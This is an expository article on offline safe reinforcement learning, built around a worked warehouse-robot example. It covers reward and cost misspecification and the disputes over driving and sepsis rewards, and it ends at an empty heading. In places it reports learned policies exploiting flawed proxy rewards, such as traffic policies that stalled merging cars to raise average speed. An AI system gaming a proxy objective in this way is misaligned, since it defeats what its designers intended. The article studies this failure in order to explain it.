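# Offline safe reinforcement learning and the limits of hand-written reward and cost functions

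## What offline safe reinforcement learning asks for

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a rule for making decisions from a fixed record of past behaviour. The rule has to do its task well while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit set in advance. Researchers develop it for robots, vehicles, industrial plants and medical treatment, where a learner that experiments freely could injure people or wreck equipment.

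In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the program must learn from old records instead of trying actions itself, and it must also keep harm within a limit. This combination is hard because the program has to work out from the records alone whether a new way of behaving would stay within that limit.

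### States, policies, rewards and costs

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed, and an *action* is what the robot does next. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Each action leads to a new state, with probabilities that the learner usually does not know. Each step also yields a numerical *reward* r, which measures progress on the task, and a numerical *cost* c, which measures harm and is zero when nothing bad happens. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and its sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs is a *trajectory*, τ.

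For example, suppose a warehouse robot chooses between a short aisle and a long one at the start of each trip. The short aisle earns a reward of 10, but 30% of trips through it end in a near miss with a worker, and each near miss has a cost of 1. The long aisle earns a reward of 6 and has no cost. Management tolerates an average cost of 0.1 per trip, or one near miss in ten trips. Each trip is an episode with one state and one decision, so the problem is simple enough to solve by hand.

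The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Write R(τ) for the total reward of an episode, C(τ) for its total cost and κ for the cost limit. The problem, as Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state it, is then

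$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]\qquad\text{while keeping}\qquad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa .$$

The goal is to maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below κ. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over everything random, including the policy's random choices.

Many papers use *discounted* totals, which multiply the reward and cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. This keeps the sums finite in tasks without a natural end. With γ = 0.99, a reward or a collision a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 as much as an immediate one, so the same κ permits more late harm than it would with an undiscounted total.

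### What a log replaces, and what it cannot

An online learner finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, give this as the main reason to train offline, since exploration inherently risks breaking the constraint during training. The problem is clearest in medicine. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat patients, and that using a partially trained one is out of the question. But hospitals have treatment histories that a learner can start from.

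Such a record is the *log*, or offline dataset. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. The *behaviour policy*, π_β, is whatever produced the actions. It is often unknown and often a mixture of several people or controllers, some careless. The warehouse log holds 100 trips, 80 through the short aisle (24 with a near miss) and 20 through the long one. Its behaviour policy averaged a reward of 9.2 and a cost of 0.24 per trip. That cost is more than twice the limit, so a faithful copy of the policy would be unsafe.

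A policy that improves on the logged behaviour must differ from it somewhere, so the learner has to estimate the results of behaviour that isn't in the log. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions. The general problem is called *distribution shift*, because the learner fits its estimates to one pattern of states and actions and then relies on them under another.

Most methods estimate two *Q-functions*. For a state s and action a, Q_r gives the expected total future reward if the robot takes a now and follows the policy afterwards, and Q_c gives the expected total future cost. A learned estimate of either is called a *critic*. In the warehouse, nothing follows the first decision, so the true values are Q_r = 10 and Q_c = 0.3 for the short aisle, and Q_r = 6 and Q_c = 0 for the long one.

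In longer tasks the learner builds these values up by the *Bellman backup*, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the two backups as

$$Q_r(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_r(s',a')],\qquad Q_c(s,a) = c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_c(s',a')].$$

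The log contains s, a, r, c and the next state s′, but the next action a′ comes from the new policy. If the log has no example of a′ in s′, the estimated value of taking it there is a guess, and the backup carries that guess into the values of earlier steps. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this *extrapolation error* and warns that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad when the data contain no similar state-action pairs.

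The errors in these guesses do not cancel out, because training favours actions with high estimated reward, including those whose reward is overestimated. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the result as gross overestimation, with policies that exploit value that does not exist. Cost is biased in the opposite direction, because a search for the safest action favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates. Suppose the robot could also cut across a loading bay, which no trip in the log does, and the critics estimated its reward at 14 and its cost at 0. Training would send the robot across the bay every time. An online learner would discover the error after a few trips, but offline the error would remain until the robot was deployed among real forklifts.

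Small errors can also grow along an episode, because one early mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, where further mistakes are more likely. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with an unusually favorable setting, where every state in the log is labeled with the best action. If a policy that imitates the labels errs with probability ε on states like those in the log, the best possible bound on its mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner can instead collect labels for the states its own policy visits, the bound grows as Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 1.

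Most offline methods therefore keep the new policy close to the logged behaviour. Keswani and colleagues write this as a further constraint, D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε, where D measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the behaviour policy's and ε here is the largest difference allowed. The four families of training method (imitation, Q-learning with a cost estimate, distribution correction and feasible regions) differ largely in how they enforce this constraint. Xu and colleagues observe that staying close to the log can conflict with safety when the log contains unsafe behaviour, as the warehouse log does.

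### The best warehouse policy and the price of a near miss

Let p be the share of trips through the short aisle. Average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and average cost is 0.3p. Reward rises with p, so the best policy raises p until the average cost reaches the limit of 0.1, at p = 1/3. The robot should therefore take the short aisle with probability 1/3 on each trip, for an average reward of 7.33.

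Without a cost limit, there is always a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, note that a CMDP may need a policy that chooses actions at random. In the warehouse, the only non-random policies are "always short", which breaks the limit, and "always long", which earns 1.33 less reward per trip than the limit allows.

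Large problems do not yield to such direct algebra, and the usual approach turns the limit into a price. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0 is the amount of reward the learner forfeits per unit of cost. The CMDP becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]-\lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]-\kappa\bigr).$$

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an inner and an outer problem. For a given λ, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The outer problem adjusts λ, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy is below it. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) had already set this up for a fixed log, as a repeated game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses λ. Xu and colleagues object that the method relies on a log collected with wide exploration, which real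 logs rarely are.

For the warehouse, the expression equals 6 + 0.1λ + p(4 − 0.3λ). The term in brackets is the net gain from taking the short aisle, which is four units of extra reward minus the penalty for 0.3 near misses. It is zero at λ = 4/0.3 ≈ 13.3. The best policy always takes the short aisle when λ is below this value and always takes the long aisle when λ is above it. At this value, every p scores the same 7.33, so maximizing the penalized reward does not single out the policy that takes the short aisle on one trip in three.

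Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed λ is enough to solve the constrained problem. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) makes the same point with a small CMDP whose best policy randomises, choosing one action with probability 2/3, while dynamic programming on the scalarized reward gives a deterministic policy.

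Adjusting λ during training makes the result depend on the limit again, but the policy may never settle. Suppose each round changes λ by ten times the gap between cost and limit, starting from λ = 13. The learner picks "always short", the cost of 0.3 exceeds the limit by 0.2, and λ rises to 15. The learner then picks "always long", and λ drops by 1 a round, to 14 and then 13, where the cycle restarts. One round in three is short, so the policy averaged over the rounds is exactly right even though the policy in every single round is wrong. Moskovitz and colleagues saw this when they trained a simulated walking figure to stay under a height limit. Within a single run, the figure swung between walking normally and lying on the ground, though the average over several runs looked stable. They changed the updates so that the final policy converges too. Vaswani and colleagues instead return an equally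 weighted mixture of all the policies from training.

### Why cost needs the better estimate

Offline, the learner never observes the true cost of its policy, so it has to adjust λ using an estimate. The reward is also estimated, but Lee and colleagues argue that errors in it do less harm. Reward estimates guide policy improvement and may be good enough if they rank the actions correctly. The cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so its absolute size matters.

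In the warehouse example, errors in the reward and the cost have very different effects. If the learner estimated the short aisle's reward as 7 instead of 10, it would still rank that aisle above the long one and choose p = 1/3. But if the log happened to contain 20 near misses instead of 24, the estimated rate would be 0.25 and the learner would choose p = 0.4. The true cost would then be 0.12, a fifth over the limit. An error of this size is ordinary, since the count in 80 short trips varies by about four from one log to the next. Because the best policy is exactly at the limit, any underestimate of the cost leads to a violation.

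The rule that only the order matters does not always hold. If we add a third aisle with reward 8 and cost 0.1, and the learner misjudges its reward as 7, the order of the three aisles is still correct. But the learner now prefers the old mixture at 7.33, which gives up 0.67 in reward per trip, though it stays within the limit. Su and colleagues say that errors about reward degrade performance, while errors about cost can cause violations, especially near the threshold.

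Vaswani and colleagues studied how much extra data this takes for a learner that can query a simulator for any state and action. If the policy may exceed the average limit by a small error ε, the number of samples needed grows as SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for S states and A actions, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same as with no limit. If the policy must meet the limit exactly, the number grows as SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), where ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. In the warehouse ζ is 0.1, and halving the limit to 0.05 would halve ζ and quadruple the number of samples needed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds the same difference between the two cases for learners that gather data by acting. Both kinds of learner have some control over what they sample, which a learner working from a log lacks, so the offline case is presumably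 no easier.

### Limits on the average and limits at every step

The limits described so far apply to an average, so the "one in three" policy produces about a hundred near misses over a thousand trips and still meets its limit. Averaging can also obscure which starting states lead to harm, since a policy may be very safe from most of them and dangerous from a few.

The alternative is a limit that holds at every step with certainty. In its strictest form, it requires c = 0 at all times. The best policy in the warehouse example then becomes always taking the long aisle, for a reward of 6 per trip. That is 1.33, or 18%, less than the average limit allowed.

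Many other forms fall between these two. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a cap on total cost that must hold in every episode. The wording of a constraint matters as much as its numerical limit. An average cost limit of 0.1 permits taking the short aisle a third of the time, but applying the same limit to every trip forbids it, because a single near miss costs 1.

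Researchers disagree about which kind to use. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, consider average limits unacceptable for safety-critical industry, since any positive limit leaves some chance of violation. *FOSP* (2024) adds that the chance grows offline, where cost values are hard to estimate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) instead keeps the average limit because it allows a wider class of policies and so a higher reward. The warehouse numbers support both positions, and the right choice depends on the harm. A company might reasonably accept an average number of near misses, but it would be much harder to defend doing the same for crushed workers.

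In some states, no policy can meet a strict limit. If a worker steps out when the robot is already halfway down the short aisle, every available action may end in a near miss. Keswani and colleagues call such states infeasible, and in them the aim changes from earning reward to keeping the violation small.

In theory, setting κ to zero makes the average version exactly equivalent to the strict one, because costs are never negative and an expected total of zero therefore rules out any violation. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its objective this way. Zheng and colleagues found this formulation hard to use with learned critics, whose estimates are seldom exactly zero because of approximation errors, so very few policies appear to qualify. They replaced the total cost with a measure of the worst violation still to come, which can be negative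 and so leaves some margin for error.

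## Writing the reward, the cost and the limit

The warehouse example assumed values of 10 and 6 for the two aisles, 1 for a near miss and 0.1 for the limit. In practice, a designer has to choose these numbers, and also decides what to measure, how to weigh one aim against another, which events count as violations and how many to tolerate. The policy is then trained as if those decisions fully described what people want.

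*Misspecification* is a gap between what a written function measures and what people want. For rewards, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as the written reward's failure to rank outcomes as the true objective would. A written cost, like a cost estimate, must also have the right magnitude. A cost that counted exactly half of all near misses would rank every policy correctly, but it would let the robot use the short aisle on two trips in three and cause twice as many near misses as management allows.

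Offline, a reward or cost function can also use only what the log contains. If the robots carried a bumper switch but no camera, the log records contacts but not near misses, and nobody can add that data afterwards.

### Stand-ins and omissions

Suppose the cost is based only on the bumper switch. Contact happens on 2% of short trips, so a cost of 1 per contact gives the short aisle an average cost of 0.02, a fifth of the limit. The limit never binds, λ falls to zero, and the robot takes the short aisle every time. Its results look excellent, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.02, but a thousand trips on the warehouse floor produce about 300 near misses, three times what management meant to allow. The danger is hard to see in the log, because eighty short trips contain only 1.6 contacts on average, and about one such log in five would contain none.

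Management could keep the contact-only cost and tighten the limit instead. Getting back to one short trip in three would require a limit of 0.0067, or one contact in 150 trips. A log of 100 trips is too small to tell whether a policy meets that limit.

Designers commonly use stand-ins for the real aim because it is often hard to measure. Xu and colleagues wanted to prolong the life of motors in three simulated robots, so they defined the cost as the torque applied at each step and limited its discounted total to 30. Torque is easy to read off a simulator and plausibly related to wear. But many steps at low torque can add up to the same cost as a few at high torque, even though they may wear a real motor differently.

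*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested what happens when a learner optimises a flawed reward. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and sorted the flaws into three kinds. They trained policies on the proxies, then scored those policies with a second function that they treated as the true reward.

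| Kind of flaw | Example from the traffic task | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right aims with the wrong relative weights | too small a penalty for lane changes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological: a different quantity for the same idea | average speed in place of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope: measurement over too small an area | speed monitored only near a merge | 1 of 1 |

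Nine cases are few, but measuring the wrong thing did more damage here than weighing the right things badly.

The speed proxy shows how such a failure happens. Small neural networks learned to merge a car onto the highway by slightly slowing the traffic already there. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but it also raised the average commute time because the people on the ramp were stuck there. The change was abrupt, as it was in four of the five harmful cases, so tests on a weaker learner would not have revealed it.

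Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of these tasks, including some where the proxy did harm. A positive correlation in ordinary data, such as a log, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a proxy is safe to optimize. However, Pan and colleagues let the learner act in a simulator during training. A policy that must stay close to logged behaviour has less room to find ways to exploit the proxy.

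The insulin task also raises the question of whose aims a function should represent. The proxy was a medical measure of risk from abnormal blood sugar, while the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient without much money. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. For a richer patient, the medical measure might have been the right reward.

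### Weights and the trade-offs they imply

When one score combines several aims, its weights determine how much of one aim the learner will give up for another. Designers seldom work out these trade-offs, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did so for published driving research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the authors.

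Nine of the ten reward functions were described in enough detail to score two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher score.

To test the remaining two, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car may crash before driving becomes no better than staying parked. If G is the total score of a trip and p the probability of arriving safely, the break-even point satisfies

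$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes}).$$

With made-up scores of 0, 100 and −100, p is 0.5, so a car that crashes on almost every second trip would count as acceptable under the function. All nine published functions would allow more crashes than the estimated rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, and the strictest would allow about 2,000 times as many. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair, but the other eight concerned ordinary driving.

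Designers use such lenient penalties because a policy crashes constantly early in training, and a realistic penalty can teach it to stay parked and learn nothing more. Knox and colleagues prefer to start from a better policy, or to start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The argument for leniency is much weaker offline, because the log already contains the driving experience and a low penalty isn't needed to keep the policy driving and collecting data.

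They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers used *reward shaping*, which means extra reward for behaviour that the designer believes will help, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Shaping can have unintended effects. For example, a penalty for changing lanes could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically at the roadside. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards among the ten papers studied in detail had that guarantee.

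### The dispute over sepsis rewards

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the standard medical test case for offline reinforcement learning. Doctors treating it must repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Hospitals have thousands of records of these choices, and researchers have disagreed for years about how to score them.

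The simplest reward is survival, and the AI Clinician, a system published in 2018, used survival at 90 days. Critics led by Jeter objected that treatment also has short-term goals, above all avoiding dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that survival is what matters to patients. They pointed to trials in which treatment aimed at short-term measures such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation led to worse survival later. In their view, doctors already give too much fluid to make these measures look good.

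That is a strong argument against stand-ins, but a reward that arrives only at the end also has drawbacks. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) acknowledges that a yes-or-no survival reward is less prone to misspecification, but adds that it makes learning less efficient and estimates of a new policy's value noisier. Both are problems when the logged data is all that is available.

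*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) therefore added a reward at every step, built from two measurements. The SOFA score rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and blood lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen. The reward is

$$r = C_0\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA unchanged and above }0] + C_1\,\Delta\text{SOFA} + C_2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate}),$$

where Δ is the change since the last step, 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the three constants are negative. The tanh function caps the lactate term, so that a single jump cannot outweigh the reward for survival at the end.

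According to the accompanying text, the reward should penalize high SOFA scores. The first term does not do this, because it subtracts the same amount per step whether a patient's score stays at 20 or at 1.

The constants matter as much as the form of the reward. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) sets them to −0.025, −0.125 and −2, with +15 for survival and −15 for death. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses −0.1, −1 and −2, with ±25 at the end, and multiplies the first constant by the SOFA score, which fixes the flat penalty. Without discounting, the difference between survival and death equals 240 points of SOFA increase under the 2024 constants and 50 under the 2022 constants. The largest possible lactate penalty equals 16 points of SOFA increase under the 2024 constants and 2 under the 2022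 constants. The two sets cannot both be right about how doctors weigh survival, SOFA and lactate. The 2022 paper chose its constants by trying several.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prefers SOFA to survival alone, but notes that its cardiovascular part counts the vasopressor dose. Cutting the dose can therefore improve the score directly, whatever happens to the patient. This may be related to a worrying result in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, where a policy trained on a SOFA-based reward recommended lower doses of both treatments for severely ill patients, although sparse data on the sickest patients could have the same effect.

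*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards under one offline algorithm, using records of 25,370 intensive-care stays. Three were hand-written: survival only, SOFA with lactate, and a score built from vital signs. For a fourth, a language model graded discharge summaries from 1 to 5 for the overall course of treatment, and the researchers learned a reward from those grades. On 150 summaries, the model's grades matched those of three clinicians about as closely as the clinicians' grades matched one another.

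For each policy, they measured how far its recommended doses were from the doses doctors gave, and whether patients did worse as that distance grew. On mortality, the learned reward did about as well as the rewards based on survival only and on SOFA with lactate. On recovery, it showed the strongest link, with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance from its policy associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week.

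This result is hard to interpret, because the policy recommends little treatment for milder cases. Doctors' treatment matches such a policy most closely when patients turn out to need little, and those patients do well anyway. Tan and colleagues adjusted for severity at the start, but not for how the illness developed afterwards. Their control, a policy that picks doses at random, cannot rule out this explanation because it does not favour low doses. A policy of giving no drugs would be a better control, as the earlier dispute shows. Jeter's group found that a no-drug policy usually scored better than the doctors, and Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimation method had kept only the healthiest patients for that comparison.

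Defining a violation is no easier than defining a reward. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a later safety study of the AI Clinician, found no expert consensus on the constraints for sepsis. It therefore defined four undesirable scenarios, covering too much or too little of each treatment, and counted how often the decisions of the system and of human doctors matched them.

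### Harm that depends on history and context

A cost function c(s, a) scores each step using only the current state and action, so it can miss harms that depend on earlier events. The third near miss with the same worker in a shift is arguably much worse than the first, but a formula based on the robot's position and speed gives all three a cost of 1. The standard fix is to add the relevant history to the state, in this case a count of each worker's earlier near misses. With offline data, this is possible only if the log records who was in the aisle.

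Rewards have the same weakness. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car at each step for the fraction of its route completed. A car that always stops halfway then earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest, though commuters would prefer the second. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that good driving depends on region, weather and surroundings, so one fixed set of weights is unlikely to suit all conditions.

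Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, add that violations tend to come in cascades. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to commit another violation a moment later, so a few episodes have very large total costs. A limit on average cost does not distinguish rare, large totals from frequent, small ones. One near miss on every tenth trip and ten near misses on every hundredth trip both average 0.1 per trip, but a safety officer would probably treat them very differently.

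### The price hidden in a limit

A limit on harm implies how much reward to give up to avoid it, even if no one specifies that amount. The multiplier λ gives the amount, which was 13.3 units of reward per near miss in the warehouse. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 near misses per trip would, on average, add 0.133 to the reward per trip and one near miss per hundred trips. If management refuses to raise the limit, it gives up that reward to avoid the extra near misses.

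Turning a limit into a price makes it easier to discuss. If a unit of reward stands for a dollar of saved labour, the company is paying about $13 to avoid a near miss, and managers and workers can both say whether that sounds right. The contact-only cost fails this check because its limit never binds, so the implied price of a contact is zero.

The price also depends on facts unrelated to how bad a near miss is. Suppose the third aisle from earlier is available, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.1. A limit slightly below 0.1 now implies a price of 20 per near miss, and a limit slightly above it implies a price of 10. Or suppose there are only the other two aisles, but demand rises and the reward for the short one increases to 14. The implied price doubles to 26.7, although the workers are in no more danger. A company that uses the same limit at two sites may therefore value its workers'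 safety very differently at each.

Government agencies often do the reverse, setting a price and letting it determine how much risk to accept. Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's figure of $11.6 million in 2020 for the *value of a statistical life*, which converts small reductions in the risk of death into money. They suggest scoring driving in money too, so that the parts of the score can be added without weights.

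Researchers rarely justify their limits in this way. Converting the discounted torque limit of 30 in Xu and colleagues' experiments into hours of motor life would require a model of wear. But their method worked across a range of limits, so a more sensible procedure is to train policies for several limits from the same log, estimate the reward and cost of each, and let the people responsible choose from the resulting curve.

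### How experts arrive at a formula

Most reward functions come from trial and error. The designer writes one, trains a policy, watches what it does and edits the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, write reward functions for an hour each. The task was set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for a simulated creature to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty at random. Participants had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

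More than half of the participants (53%) wrote a reward whose best policy was wrong. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, even though the numbers look reasonable.

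The usual cause was that people rated how good each state seemed on its own, which 83% of participants did at some point. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a small, steady reward can beat a large one that is risky to reach. Only about 30% mentioned this. Anyone who writes a cost function can make the same mistake, because a small cost that recurs at every step can add up to more than the cost of a serious accident.

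A reward can also work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner on 5,196 versions of the reward and ranked the versions by how well the creature ate. They then changed only the discount factor γ and ranked the versions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical order. A reward borrowed from an online study may therefore work badly with an offline method, even on the same task.

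A designer working offline does not watch the policy act, so they can miss problems they would quickly notice if it were running, such as a creature that never leaves the water.

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to do much of the trial and error in writing rewards. In systems such as Eureka, the model writes the reward as program code, a simulator trains a policy on it, and the model uses the results to revise the reward. *ROOT* (2026), a method for finding rewards for behaviour that a user specifies, cites a growing body of such work, including REvolve, which uses human feedback, and RF-Agent, which searches a tree of candidate rewards. These systems make drafting much easier, but they still need some measure of success to compare the drafts, and usually a simulator, so they don't solve the problem for a designer who has only logged data.

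*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric that does work on logged data. It compares how a person ranks sets of behaviour with how the reward function ranks them. Suppose the warehouse's safety manager sees two records of 100 trips, each with one contact, where the first has 24 near misses and the second has none. The manager will clearly prefer the second, but the contact-only cost scores them the same. As the paper warns, the metric is only as good as the stated preferences.

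### A written reward as evidence of intent

If experts get rewards right for the situations they have in mind and wrong elsewhere, a learner could take that into account. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made in a particular setting. Write w̃ for the written reward, w for a candidate true reward and M for the setting in which the designer developed it. Then

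$$P(w\mid \tilde w, M)\ \propto\ P(\tilde w\mid w, M)\,P(w).$$

The first factor on the right is large when following w̃ in setting M leads to behaviour that also scores highly under w. The second is how plausible w was to begin with.

Suppose an engineer wrote the contact-only function for an older warehouse, where a fence kept workers out of the short aisle and near misses never happened. The true penalty for a near miss might be 0 or 20 units of reward, with equal odds. Both penalties would have produced the same behaviour there, so the written function gives no evidence about which is right. In the new warehouse, the short aisle is worth 10 if the penalty is 0 and 4 if it is 20. Its average value, 7, is higher than the long aisle's 6, but a cautious planner that compares worst cases takes the long aisle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend this kind of caution in unfamiliar settings.

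Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because so many of their participants' rewards worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. Two related methods are meant to get better evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has people write a separate reward for each environment and then combines these into a probability distribution over the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments where the current reward leads to bad behaviour and shows them to the designer. In tests with a simulated designer, this worked better than showing random or difficult-looking scenes. One of the most useful environments it found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led the vehicle to crash.

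All of this requires knowing which situations the designer considered. An offline project could record them with almost no effort when someone writes the function, but it is hard to reconstruct them years later from a log and a formula.

### What written functions offer, and what a separate cost adds

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that reward and cost functions that accurately reflect human values are difficult to write in many complex domains, and they replace both with human judgements. The studies of driving rewards and of expert designers support this claim about difficulty. Whether human judgements work better depends on how people give them and how a learner uses them.

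An advantage of written functions is that people can read them. A reader can find the flat SOFA penalty with one line of algebra, and Knox and colleagues could test nine driving rewards without training a policy. A learned reward is usually a neural network, which people can't read in this way. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) also shows that a learned reward with low error on its data can still produce a policy far worse than the best one, because optimisation moves the policy away from those data. Some of the driving checks also work on learned rewards, since they only need scores for a few imagined trips.

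Hand-written reward and cost functions can also be tied to rules that outsiders enforce. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision and how far the cars travel between human takeovers. These measures are crude, but a regulator can check them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that a reward design assumes a stable environment, and proposes that designers publicly document their choices in Reward Reports. Yet only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave its full reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

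Another benefit of keeping the cost separate from the reward is that rescaling the reward doesn't change the robot's behavior. Suppose the warehouse starts counting in half-dollars, which doubles its rewards to 20 and 12. With a fixed penalty of 15 per near miss, the robot switches from always taking the long aisle to always taking the short one. With a limit of 0.1 near misses, it still takes the short aisle one trip in three. A strict limit on collisions would also have ruled out the crash that scored higher than staying parked under seven of the nine driving rewards.

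Separating the cost from the reward does nothing to prevent a harm that is missing from the cost, as the bumper switch shows. It also removes any incentive to be safer than the limit requires. Suppose the limit were 0.3 and the robot could drive slowly through the short aisle, for a reward of 9.9 and near misses on 10% of trips. It would still drive fast, for a reward of 10 and near misses on 30% of trips, because that is within the limit.

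The weighting problem returns when one cost covers several harms. Suppose the warehouse installs cameras and counts both near misses and contacts. If each contact counts 1, like a near miss, the short aisle's cost is 0.32 per trip and the robot uses it on 31% of trips. If each contact counts 15, the cost is 0.6 and the share falls to 17%. A separate limit for contacts removes the need for that weight, but someone then has to choose the limit. With a limit of one contact per 500 trips, the robot would use the short aisle on 10% of trips.

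## Checking the logged data before training

Even with a well-written cost function, an offline method can learn which behaviour leads to cost only from the log. Because the log is fixed, it makes sense to check it for faults before choosing a method. A count or a simple plot reveals some faults, but others are not visible in the data and can be found only by asking the people who produced it.

### Coverage and mixed behaviour

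Coverage is how often each action appears in the log for each kind of state. A log's total size is a poor guide to its coverage. For example, the warehouse log has 100 trips but none across the loading bay.

The 20 clean trips through the long aisle are also weaker evidence than they look. If 14% of long trips ended in a near miss, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 trips. The log alone is therefore not enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the long aisle breaks the limit of 0.1, which would take 29 clean trips.

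The log's coverage depends on who or what was in control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists demonstrations, random behaviour, production controllers and human decisions of mixed quality among the possible sources. Expert demonstrations seldom include mistakes or recoveries from them, while random behaviour tries many actions but rarely finishes the task. Mixing sources can also cause problems. If half the operators steer left around a pallet and half steer right, a policy fitted to their average steers into it. Recording who or what was in control helps a great deal.

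### Plotting cost against reward

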